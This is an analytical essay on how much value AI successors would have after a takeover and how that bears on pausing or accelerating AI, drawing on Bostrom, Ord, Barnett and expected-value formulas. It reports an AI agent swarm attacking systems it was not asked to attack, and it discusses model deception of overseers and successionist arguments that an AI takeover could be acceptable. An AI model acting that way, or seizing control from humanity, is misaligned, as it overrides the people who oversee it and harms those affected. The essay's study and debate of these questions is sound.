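# Valuing AI successors in arguments for pausing or accelerating AI

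## What does it mean to count AI successors as valuable in a decision about pausing AI?

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers inside and outside those companies worry that such systems could escape human control and take power from humanity, an outcome known as an AI takeover. One proposed response is a pause, which would deliberately delay the development or deployment of the most capable AI for months or indefinitely. Supporters expect developers to use the time to make the technology safer. Opponents reply that a pause would also delay any benefits of advanced AI.

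In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. He still wants AI companies to slow down, because he thinks this would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and writes that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

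Most of the public argument is about how large that risk is and how much a delay would reduce it. Neither question covers what might happen after a takeover. The AI systems that replaced humanity as the main holders of power and resources (AI successors, from here on) might build a civilisation, spread into space, and perhaps have experiences that matter to them. How bad humanity's removal would be depends partly on how valuable that civilisation would be.

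Suppose Ruth and Omar agree on every forecast. Both think the chance of AI takeover is 20 percent if development continues at full speed and 10 percent if it pauses for two years, and they agree on what would be lost by waiting. (These figures are invented for illustration.) Ruth thinks a future under AI rule would be worthless, so for her the pause gains a tenth of the value of a human-directed future, and the losses from waiting would have to be very large to outweigh that. Omar thinks a civilisation of AIs would be worth just as much as a human one, so he sees no benefit in lowering the chance of takeover, only the losses from waiting. Better evidence about that chance won't change his mind.

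The gain from a pause is the drop in the probability of a takeover multiplied by the value a takeover would destroy, so intermediate views of the AI future give intermediate gains. If Omar rated the AI future at nine-tenths of the human one, the same pause would gain, by his estimate, a hundredth of the value of a human-directed future. If Ruth came to expect an AI future so full of suffering that it was worse than an empty universe, the gain by her estimate would be more than a tenth.

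The successor ratio, s, is the value of a future that AI successors run divided by the value of a future that humans direct. If s is negative, the successors' future is worse than nothing. If s is 0, it is worthless, and if s is 1, it is as good as the human-directed future, which is called parity. The successionist premise is the assumption that s is about 1 or higher.

The ratio s compares futures by who holds power. The future in the denominator, which humans direct, could contain billions of artificial minds, some with welfare of their own. Someone can therefore care a great deal about AI welfare and still assign s a low value.

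It also depends on which successor one has in mind. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* describes one form of successionism as "replace every human with a copy of Claude 3 opus" (an Anthropic chatbot from 2024), and calls anyone who prefers it crazy because such a system could not sustain itself. The same writer can imagine people feeling differently about a compassionate, poetic "Claude 17". For a decision about pausing, the relevant s is that of the successor a takeover would probably produce. That successor would be a system its developers failed to keep under control, and it may be very different from the best AI anyone can imagine.

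### Unlikely, not bad, or good

Someone who says they aren't worried about AI takeover might mean that it is unlikely, that it would not be bad, or that it would be good. People often conflate these claims, which need quite different support.

"Takeover is unlikely" is a claim about p, the probability of takeover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that this probability isn't fixed. He thinks it depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, p could become very small. A small p limits what a pause can achieve, since a pause can't cut a 2 percent risk by more than two percentage points. But a small p doesn't affect s. Someone can think takeover is improbable and also think it would be the worst thing that could happen.

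"Unlikely" can also describe a wide range of probabilities. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). In ordinary speech that is unlikely, but Hinton also warns that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

"Takeover would not be bad" is a claim about s. On the weak reading, the AI future would have some value, so s is above zero. Takeover could still be a disaster, since an s of 0.3 means losing seven-tenths of what was at stake. On the strong reading, the AI future would be as valuable as the human one, so s is 1. Omar's position is that lowering p gains nothing, whatever p is, and this requires the strong reading. Anyone who argues only for the weak reading and then assumes the strong one has left out most of the argument.

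When successionists say that takeover would be good, they mean that s is greater than 1. If they are right, lowering the chance of takeover makes the expected outcome worse. A pause then does some harm through delay, and more if it succeeds in making takeover less likely.

Evidence about p does not settle s. If an evaluator catches a model deceiving its overseers, that is a reason to raise p, but the test cannot measure s, the value of a civilisation of that model's descendants. That value depends on whether such systems have welfare at all and on what makes a future valuable.

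*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such ideas spread, distinguishes these claims but traces them to one source. It argues that people who both build AI and fear it feel a painful tension and look for stories that relieve it. "The risk is not that high" is one popular story, and successionism is a less common one. This theory is about why people come to hold a belief, and comforting beliefs are sometimes true, so it is weak evidence about s. It is a decent reason to ask an unworried AI developer which of the claims they are making.

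### Whose welfare goes into the sum

Whether s could be close to 1 depends first on whose lives count. On the total view (also called the impersonal view), the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it, including the welfare of beings who exist only because of our choice. For example, settlers could turn an empty valley into a village where 500 people would live good lives a century from now, without making anyone else worse off. On the total view, settling the valley is better by the total welfare of those 500 people.

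On the person-affecting view, we should judge a choice by how it affects people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. A doctor who withholds a cure from a living patient harms that patient, but a couple who decide against having a child harm nobody, even if the child would have been happy, because no child exists to miss out.

AI successors are in the same position as the valley's villagers. They would exist only if humans built them, but the total view doesn't leave them out for that reason. Parity is therefore possible, but far from established. If the successors feel nothing, their total welfare is zero however much they build, so s is 0 on the total view.

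The person-affecting view gives AI successors far less weight. If a takeover killed everyone now alive, the happiness of the machines that came afterwards would not make up for any of the loss. But this view also largely excludes distant human generations, since which people are born in later centuries depends on what we do now. That leaves mainly people alive today, who might be killed by a takeover or, if AI is delayed, might die of diseases it could have cured. So someone can refuse to count successors and still oppose a pause. Amodei's story about his father, for example, is an argument against delay that doesn't depend on any view about successors.

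### Who welcomes succession, and who merely accepts it

In *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 28 May 2026), Sigal Samuel calls for a new humanism before the "AI successionists" win. Samuel also discussed the subject on a Vox podcast, The Gray Area, whose episode notes describe successionism as a growing movement that sees AI as humanity's rightful successor. The label covers people who want quite different things.

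Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is the usual first example. According to Elon Musk, Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of future digital life. The charge has the same form as an accusation of racism, with the premise that species membership alone is no reason to favour one being over another. Someone can accept that premise and still ask whether a given AI has any welfare, or whether its goals are worth anything, so the premise removes only one reason for setting s below 1. It also doesn't imply that anyone should want humans gone.

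Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, goes further. In remarks quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he began his answer with "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." He accepts that AIs might replace humans and doesn't give humans a special claim on the future, but he does not say here that replacement is a goal.

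Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who held a symposium in 2025 under the title "Worthy Successor", wants humanity eventually to create an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly hand it the future. Someone with this goal has reason to fear an unworthy successor, and so may have a stronger motive for delay than a person who doesn't care what comes next. A person can consistently want AI to succeed humanity and still support a pause, if they think today's methods would produce an unworthy successor.

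Letting AI make some decisions is another distinct position. In November 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources in reporting that many people at Anthropic think humans should cede some of their decisions to superintelligent AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes the report and Amodei's reply that it is absurd to suggest he wants to "surrender human free will" and that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Even if the report is accurate, AI has not succeeded a society that delegates some decisions to it and can take them back.

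Other company leaders reject succession in public. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that we "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Common Dreams reported. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes the company's commitment that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. If this is a claim about total value, it implies a low s, because it ranks a human future without superintelligence above a successor's future with it. The commitment could equally rest on a right to self-government that doesn't depend on adding up welfare.

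### What pause proposals ask for

The loss from a pause depends on its length, T. The proposals under discussion in late 2026 range from two weeks to forever, and several of the people who wrote them would not call them pauses.

The shortest pauses apply to a single step. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, and Amodei says this delay could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). He has suggested that legislation require a wait of 60 to 90 days at the same step (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). He also says that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

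In his September essay, Amodei discusses a longer delay. He writes that the risk would fall a great deal if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026. By "pacing" Amodei means giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, while training continues. In the November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Even if he calls it pacing rather than a pause, deliberately delaying the most capable systems by a year or two has the same structure as Ruth and Omar's problem.

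Other proposals set a condition instead of a date. OpenAI wants industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. The limits could move as safeguards improve, so T might be short or very long. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would stop advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. Advanced systems could then return with federal approval.

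Their bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill and speaks for himself, calls an existential catastrophe for humanity the "most likely outcome" of the current path. With p that high, a successful ban would matter enormously for almost any s well below 1. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

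Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They propose an international treaty with no expiry date, which could still end if its members agreed that someone had learned to build such systems safely. So there is no fixed T to put into the sum, and the estimated loss from waiting depends on a guess about when, if ever, they would agree.

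## Why did the astronomical waste argument favour caution, and does it still if AIs outlive us?

A treaty with no expiry date might hold for decades, so its downside depends on how much long-run value is lost with each year of waiting. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the best-known attempt to estimate that loss in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He observed that energy from stars is going to waste every second when it could be supporting good lives. He estimated that delay loses an enormous number of potential lives, but concluded that people who care about those lives should put safety far ahead of speed.

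### Ten trillion stars

Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. Drawing on earlier work, he assumes that an advanced civilisation could run 10⁴² operations per second on the energy of one star. A human brain is typically estimated to perform 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating enough of its surroundings to give it ordinary human experiences would add little. Multiplying the number of stars by the computing power per star, then dividing by the needs of one brain, gives room for 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom converts to roughly 10²⁹ lives per second.

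He also gives a figure that counts only biological humans, for readers who doubt that a simulation could live a life. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and every second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives.

These sums depend on the moral assumptions that the lives are worth living, and that a good life counts for as much in a million years as it does now and as much in a crowded universe as in an empty one. The total view satisfies these assumptions. Bostrom thinks other views lead to much the same conclusion if at least some important part of what they value adds up in this way.

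Bostrom argues that avoiding extinction matters more than settling space quickly, because failure would lose far more lives than delay. Settling space one second sooner would add 10²⁹ lives, more than any charity could save. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a civilisation that starts ten years late still has nearly all of that time ahead of it, while one that destroys itself has none. He writes that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

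### The loss from one year of delay

That comparison implies a value for the delay loss, ε, the fraction of the long-run future's value lost with each year of delay. Cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point gains 0.01 of the future's value. If 10 million years of delay would cancel that gain, each year loses 0.01 divided by 10 million, or one part in a billion. Bostrom wrote "over" 10 million years, so ε is at most a billionth on his figures.

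The lifespan of galaxies leads to the same answer. If the usable future lasted a billion years and produced value at a steady rate, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total, and a 10-million-year delay would lose one percent.

Other estimates of ε are smaller still. Christiano (2013), in an essay also titled *Astronomical waste*, argues that because the universe has already lasted more than 10 billion years, it would be surprising if natural processes were now destroying its usable value faster than about one part in 10 billion a year. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) looks instead at the expansion of space, which carries galaxies permanently out of our reach, and puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion.

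A rough, illustrative calculation supports Ord's figure. A ship travelling at almost the speed of light could eventually reach places that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light year each year. A sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so the reachable volume shrinks each year by about three parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. About three galaxies become unreachable each year.

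These estimates all assume a future lasting billions of years. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives an example with a much shorter one. If humanity lasts a million years, which is typical for a species, then moving progress forward by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in our chance of surviving the near future. That makes ε a thousand times larger than Bostrom's ceiling.

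| Basis of the estimate | Delay loss per year (ε) | Delay that cancels one percentage point of extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: comparison with existential risk | at most 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years or more |
| Ord: galaxies moving out of reach | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
| Christiano: age of the universe | at most 1 in 10 billion | 100 million years or more |
| Ord: a future of only a million years | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 years |

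(The right-hand column is an illustration. It divides 0.01 by ε.)

The estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand, but the difference hardly matters for most pause proposals. Even on the highest estimate, a two-year pause loses two millionths of the future's value. If extinction would leave nobody in the universe, almost any real reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a two-year delay.

### Does an AI takeover leave the stars unused?

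Bostrom's comparison favours caution because an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly everything that a delay would only postpone. An asteroid that killed all intelligent life on Earth would cause that loss, but AI successors might not, since they could settle the supercluster themselves.

Someone who uses Bostrom's larger estimate of future lives can't object to AI successors just because they would run on computers. That estimate is 10¹⁵ times his biological one, so practically every life in it is digital. But the lives he counts are simulated humans. He gets the number by estimating what it would take to reproduce a human brain and give it experiences like ours. A person can believe that a faithful copy of a human brain would be conscious and still doubt that AIs distantly descended from a chatbot would feel anything.

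Bostrom also assumes that the future lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, because most human lives already are and any civilisation able to settle the supercluster could also provide at least minimally good conditions. This seems reasonable for humans, but an AI that had taken over the world against its developers' wishes might be able to create good lives without wanting to. The paper's abstract explains safety as "the probability that colonization will eventually occur". Under that wording, an AI that killed everyone and then colonised the galaxies would count as a success, even if the lives that followed were not worth living.

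His definition of existential risk does better. It covers outcomes that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and it does not mention humans. AI successors would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. If they killed every human and went on to build a lasting civilisation, Earth-originating intelligent life would still exist, so the annihilation clause would not apply.

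Under the remaining clause, about potential, whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what the successors would do with the universe. Suppose two AIs carry out the same massacre. One then turns every galaxy it reaches into machinery that nobody experiences or enjoys, while the other's descendants live rich and happy lives for billions of years. The first future is an existential catastrophe, but the second need not be. Classifying a takeover therefore requires an estimate of the successor ratio, s.

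In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks that replacing *Homo sapiens* with some other kind of entity, including an AI we made, "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view", provided the new species also has what makes humans special. She takes this to be intelligence and a high degree of sentience (the capacity to feel). When she defines existential catastrophe as a kind of extinction, she therefore adds "sentient" to Bostrom's formula, making it the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

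If the aim is a long future full of good lives, the AIs that take over may not need to be sentient themselves. In a footnote, Greaves describes an AI that feels nothing, takes over, and then creates large numbers of other beings with high welfare.

Some definitions of existential risk do mention our species. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, finds both kinds of definition in Bostrom's own work, since in 2002 he also described existential risks as those that imperil "humankind as a whole". If a catastrophe means the end of humankind, then human extinction at the hands of flourishing AIs counts. This definition has the advantage that anyone can check whether it applies without a theory of value. But someone who applies it to an AI takeover can't simply borrow Bostrom's conclusion that nothing else matters nearly as much, because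 he reached that conclusion by counting the lives that would never happen, and an astronomical number of lives would still happen if the AI successors flourished.

*Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a passage in which Ord says he does not mean to exclude the value of successors to *Homo sapiens*, although his definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, sounds like one of the species definitions. He focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. That rationale would extend to an AI successor that also responded to them, but not to one that pursued a fixed goal no argument could change.

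Whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on how much value is lost. When Ord compares risk reduction with faster progress, he treats whatever remains after an existential catastrophe as worth zero. He says in a footnote that about a tenth of the original value is the most that could remain for an event to count as one. By that standard, a takeover with an s of 0.3 would be a disaster but not an existential catastrophe.

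So the label is a poor guide to the decision. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that an exclusive focus on existential risk makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless, and that the usual reasons for expecting that split are inadequate. If futures under AI successors can fall anywhere in between, it is more useful to ask how much value a takeover would destroy than whether the loss crosses a threshold.

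### Delayed expansion and flawed expansion

Careless use of the phrase "astronomical waste" makes all of this harder to see. Bostrom used it for the value lost through delay, but many later writers use it for the value lost by never expanding at all. The wiki entry *Astronomical waste* collects examples, including Carl Shulman's remark about "the expected Astronomical Waste if humanity were rendered extinct by a sudden asteroid impact". It recommends using "astronomical stakes" for the value lost through extinction and keeping "astronomical waste" for the value lost through delay.

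Both sides can misapply the astronomical waste argument. People who want to accelerate AI can cite the 10²⁹ potential lives lost with each second of delay as though Bostrom had argued for speed. The number is right, but his argument favours caution because delay loses only a tiny share of what is at stake. People who want a pause can warn that an AI takeover would be an astronomical waste, but this assumes the universe would be left empty, when AI successors might fill it.

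An AI takeover followed by expansion is neither a delay nor a failure to expand. If it is flawed, it belongs in the category of "flawed" expansion, which the wiki entry mentions in passing. People disagree about whether it is flawed, and how badly.

### The asteroid and the takeover

In 2025, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and leans towards speeding it up, based an objection on this gap. He was objecting to what he calls the standard case for delaying AI, which he had heard over several years from effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. The standard case begins with Bostrom's claim that even a tiny cut in existential risk outweighs any speeding up of progress. It then adds that AI is an existential risk, and that delay would reduce the risk by giving researchers and regulators more time. It concludes that AI should be delayed, even if people alive today have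 to wait longer for cures.

Barnett objects to the link between these steps. Bostrom's claim is about losing the future. A giant asteroid that killed everyone on Earth would also prevent any later civilisation, so deflecting it would save everything that might have happened here afterwards. If AIs took over and humans died out, the AIs could still build a civilisation across many galaxies, with beings in it whose lives go well or badly. Preventing the takeover would change who lives in the future, but it might not change how much good the future contains, which is what a utilitarian adds up.

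Barnett thinks that replacement by AI resembles the ordinary turnover of generations more than it resembles an asteroid strike. Everyone who runs the world today will be dead in a century or so, and people who don't yet exist will run it instead. Each of those deaths is bad, but nobody describes the handover as the loss of the future. Barnett still calls human extinction a terrible outcome for whoever is alive at the time, but that loss is far smaller than Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives a century.

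He concludes from this that the standard case for delay rests on a preference for the human species as a category. He grants that a utilitarian could still defend delay by arguing that AIs would feel nothing, that a misaligned AI would cause immense suffering, or that humans are more likely than AIs to promote welfare. But he says that people who want delay seldom make these arguments, and that many effective altruists hold theories of consciousness that imply AIs probably would be conscious.

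The contrast with the asteroid is sound, and it shows that the standard case needs the further premise that a successor future would be worth much less than a human one. Barnett's account of what his opponents have in mind is less convincing, because someone who leaves that premise unstated may be loyal to the species or may simply find it obvious that runaway AIs would fill the universe with nothing of value.

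### Who has to prove what

Readers of Barnett's post replied that parity is a very strong claim and that he had given no evidence for it. One thought people should be very uncertain about how the value of an AI civilisation compares with that of a human one, and about whether AIs have moral value at all. The same reader argued that calling opponents speciesist does not shift the burden of proof onto them.

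Barnett answered that the uncertainty is symmetric, since an AI civilisation could turn out far better or far worse than a human one and we have little information either way. He would treat neither outcome as the default and would suspend judgement until better evidence arrives. He also pointed out that the post claimed only that the usual argument for delay lacks a premise it needs. He finds rough parity between human and AI civilisations plausible, but his criticism doesn't depend on it.

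He is right about the narrower claim, since pointing out a missing premise doesn't require proving it false. But suspending judgement doesn't help a government that has to decide whether to pause, because going ahead is also a decision. As an illustration, someone who thinks the successors' future is equally likely to be worthless or as good as ours would expect a takeover to destroy, on average, half the future's value. For that person, cutting the risk by one percentage point would still be worth 5 million years of delay, half of Bostrom's figure.

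Uncertainty would cancel the case for caution only if the possible futures that are better than ours balanced the ones that are worse, counting both how likely they are and how much better or worse they are, so that their average value was about the same as ours. Our ignorance does not establish this balance, which is a substantial claim about what AIs would be like and what makes a future good, and needs its own evidence.

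Another reply to the comparison with generations is that our grandchildren will share most of our genes and much of our culture, so they will probably care about many of the same things. People also inherit obligations to those who come after them and arguably have no right to trade away their descendants' influence. Barnett responded that the AIs likely to exist will not be arbitrary minds either, because developers train them on human data. He also asked whose values "our" values are, given how much living people disagree. Training on human writing makes a successor less alien than a random mind, but a takeover would mean that the training had failed in at least one important respect.

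### What speeding up history is worth

If a future run by AI successors would be as valuable as one run by humans, preventing a takeover gains the long-run future nothing. Bostrom's astronomical waste argument then gives a reason to hurry, since each year of waiting still loses a small amount of value, ε. Ord has examined more closely when moving history forward does any good, and finds that it depends on how history ends.

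Ord pictures humanity's future as a curve. Its height at any moment is the value humanity is producing per year, and the area underneath is the value of the whole future. Advancing all progress by one year slides the curve one year to the left. If something outside our control, such as the sun burning out, fixes the end date, then humanity skips a year at today's level and gains an extra year at the final level. The gain, which could be huge, is about v_τ − v₀, where v₀ is today's value per year and v_τ is the value per year at the end.

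Suppose instead that progress itself brings the end, for example through an invention that kills everyone soon after its discovery. Advancing progress by a year then also brings the end forward by a year. Humanity loses a year at today's level, worth about v₀, and gets nothing in return. Ord returns to this case in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), where he compares it to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. Ord argues that advocates of progress rarely ask which kind of ending to expect, though he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress.

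If humans will go extinct a fixed time after AI reaches some level of capability, a one-year pause gives humanity one more year, even if it does nothing to make AI safer.

The value of successors matters here because it affects when the curve ends. If a takeover leaves a dead universe, the curve ends there, and progress will have brought on that ending. If the successors' lives count and go well, the curve continues past the last human until the stars run down, a date that no research schedule affects. An earlier start then has value again, though only Bostrom's billionth per year or less. Ord's curves don't settle which picture is right. In a discussion of his chapter, *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, he explains that he does not intend them to measure all the value in the universe.

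Ord also describes a way in which faster progress could be good even if progress eventually brings about humanity's end. Moving forward by a year might let humanity skip a year's dangers, which can matter far more than waste. The *Astronomical waste* entry supposes a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over a decade. That risk would reduce the future's expected value by a thousandth, while leaving the stars unused for ten years would reduce it by perhaps a billionth. If advanced AI would quickly end the danger of nuclear war or engineered pandemics, the strongest long-run objection to a pause is the extra years spent exposed to them. But AI could also make those dangers worse.

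A pause on frontier AI would delay the most capable systems while medicine, diplomacy and AI safety research continued. Ord calls such selective change differential progress, and treats it as a separate intervention that needs its own justification. He adds that if advancing all progress at once would be harmful but advancing some parts of it would be good, then advancing only the remaining parts is probably worse than advancing everything, which is an uncomfortable conclusion for people who want everything to go faster.

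## How does the value given to successors change the balance between pausing and going ahead?

Ruth and Omar agreed on every forecast but disagreed about a two-year pause. Writing the choice as a formula shows how close to parity someone's estimate of s must be before they should side with Omar.

Call the value of a human-directed future V. If developers go ahead at full speed, AI takes over with probability p, and the future is then worth sV. Otherwise humans keep control and the future is worth V. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives:

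*Value of going ahead* = (1 − p)V + psV = V[1 − p(1 − s)]

Here 1 − s is the share of the future's value that a takeover would destroy. If p is 10 percent and the successors' future would be half as good as ours, the expected loss from going ahead is 5 percent of V.

A pause of T years lowers the probability of takeover from p to p − Δ. It also postpones the whole future, which loses a fraction ε of its value for each year of waiting:

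*Value of pausing* = (1 − εT)V[1 − (p − Δ)(1 − s)]

Subtracting the value of going ahead from the value of pausing leaves:

*Net gain from pausing* = V{Δ(1 − s) − εT[1 − (p − Δ)(1 − s)]}

The benefit of pausing is Δ(1 − s), the drop in risk multiplied by the share of value that a takeover would destroy. The part after the minus sign is the loss from delay. It multiplies εT, the fraction lost by waiting, by the square bracket, which is the expected value, as a share of V, of the future that the pause postpones. When the risk of takeover is small, the bracket is close to 1 and makes little difference.

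Suppose the risk of takeover is 10 percent and a ten-year pause would lower it to 9 percent. Suppose also that each year of delay loses one part in a billion of the future's value, the upper limit that follows from Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste.

| Successor ratio (s) | Benefit of lower risk | Cost of delay | Net gain from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01V | about 0.00000001V | about 0.01V |
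| 0.5 | 0.005V | about 0.00000001V | about 0.005V |
| 0.9 | 0.001V | about 0.00000001V | about 0.001V |
| 1 | 0 | 0.00000001V | −0.00000001V |
| 1.1 | −0.001V | about 0.00000001V | about −0.001V |

### How close to parity is close enough?

If AI successors are nine-tenths as valuable as us rather than worthless, the benefit of pausing falls by nine-tenths but is still about 100,000 times the downside. Giving successors partial value therefore makes pausing less important, but still worthwhile.

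The benefit of pausing equals its cost when 1 − s is approximately εT/Δ. In the illustration, that is ten billionths divided by one hundredth, or one millionth, so pausing is better until s rises above about 0.999999. Even for Ord's future of only a million years, s has to exceed about 0.999 for going ahead to be better. Ruth and Omar's pause takes ten percentage points off the risk in two years, so going ahead would be better only if s fell short of 1 by less than one part in 50 million.

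Saying that s is "about 1" doesn't yet give a reason for or against a pause, because nobody can estimate the value of a machine civilisation to six decimal places. At 0.99 the illustrative pause gains a ten-thousandth of V, and at 1.01 it loses about the same amount. Either figure is ten thousand times the value lost as stars burn during the delay. So for almost anyone near parity, the choice depends on whether their best estimate of s is above or below 1, and hardly at all on the loss from delay.

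Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that under total utilitarianism, unaligned AIs "don't seem clearly bad in expectation relative to their alternatives". That description might also fit an s of 0.9, at which the illustrative pause is still worthwhile.

Omar, who is at exact parity, is one of the rare people whose decision depends only on the delay. He opposes the two-year pause because it would lose two billionths of V. That is a tiny fraction, but on Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ simulated lives a century, it is still about 2 × 10³⁶ lives.

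At s = 1.1, nearly all of the loss from a pause comes from making takeover less likely, and a pause that had no effect on the risk would lose only the hundred-millionth. Anyone who rates successors above parity also has a reason to oppose safety research that helps humans keep control, even if it delays nothing, which is a much stranger position than wanting AI sooner.

The large number of digital minds that could exist doesn't favour either pausing or going ahead. V multiplies the whole formula, so making the future a trillion times more populous makes both the gain and the loss a trillion times larger. A human-directed civilisation could also run digital minds powered by the same stars, so the number of AI lives is a reason to raise s only if AI successors would create more welfare than humans would with the same resources, perhaps because humans would refuse to build those minds or would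 treat them badly.

### Giving paperclips a positive value

A LessWrong post, *Pausing AI is positive expected value*, makes a similar calculation in dollars. It compares superintelligence by 2034, with a 50 percent chance of going well, to superintelligence in 2100, with a 70 percent chance. A good outcome is worth 10²⁶ dollars. The 66-year delay loses 1 percent of that, or 10²⁴ dollars, because people would die of cancer and old age in the meantime. A bad outcome is worth −10¹⁸ dollars, for the loss of a trillion future human lives at a million dollars each. The expected value is about 5 × 10²⁵ dollars for going ahead and about 7 × 10²⁵ for waiting. According to the post, other reasonable numbers probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

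Under those figures, successors count for almost nothing, since −10¹⁸ is only a hundred-millionth the size of 10²⁶ and s is effectively zero. One reader objected that a "paperclipped" universe, meaning one that an AI has filled with whatever its goal happened to favour, would not be worthless. The term comes from a thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips. The reader argued that if the AI inhabitants had even a little value, a universe full of them would have a lot. The reader instead scored a dead universe at 0, a paperclipped one at 100 to 1,100, a glorious human future at 1,000 to 1,100, and one full of suffering at −10,000. The reader wrote that with these payoffs, opposing a pause "doesn't sound so crazy".

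The author replied that anyone who thinks the paperclip outcome is good can use the formula to conclude that rushing is good. This concedes too much. With the post's own 20-point drop in risk and 1 percent delay loss, waiting remains better until s reaches about 0.95. The reader's scores allow anything from roughly 0.1 to 1.1, so only the top of that range favours going ahead. At the midpoints, 600 for paperclips and 1,050 for the human future, s is about 0.57. Going ahead is then worth 0.79V and waiting 0.86V. (These calculations are illustrations.)

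The reader is right that a little value per being could add up to a vast total, but that total should be compared with the value of what humans would have done with the same universe. The reader also values the future full of suffering at −10,000. If a takeover had about a 6 percent chance of producing that future, this would be enough to cancel the average value of the paperclip outcome at its midpoint.

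### The same verdict from a discount rate

Someone who agrees with Ruth that AI successors would be worthless can still reach Omar's verdict just by discounting the future, which means giving welfare less weight the later it occurs. At a rate of 1 percent a year, a ten-year delay loses 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent, of the future's value. The 1 percent rate is ten million times Bostrom's ceiling for ε.

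In the illustration with s = 0, going ahead is worth 0.9V and the ten-year pause is worth about 0.82V. To match going ahead, the pause would have to remove about 9.5 of the 10 percentage points of risk. A one-point reduction would justify a pause of only about thirteen months.

Rates of this size are common in economics. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a post that summarises and extends a paper of the same name by the economist Chad Jones, gives roughly 2 to 4 percent as the range that the US and UK governments use, and less than 1 percent for people focused on the long-term future. Governments mostly apply such rates to money, partly because they expect later generations to be richer, but that isn't a reason to count a later person's happiness for less.

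Discounting happiness itself at 1 percent a year makes a good life a thousand years from now count for about one 23,000th of the same life today. Distant galaxies then contribute almost nothing to V, whoever settles them. So an advocate of speed can't cite Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ lives a century and also discount at 1 percent, because discounting removes nearly all the value of those lives.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate when a planner would accept human extinction in return for faster growth. In one case, the planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year, AI raises economic growth to 30 percent a year, and extra consumption keeps adding to happiness without limit (they use a logarithmic curve). This planner would accept the certainty of extinction if it came at least 42 years after AI took charge. A planner who didn't discount the future would not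 accept extinction at any date, because a future that never ends has infinite value in their model.

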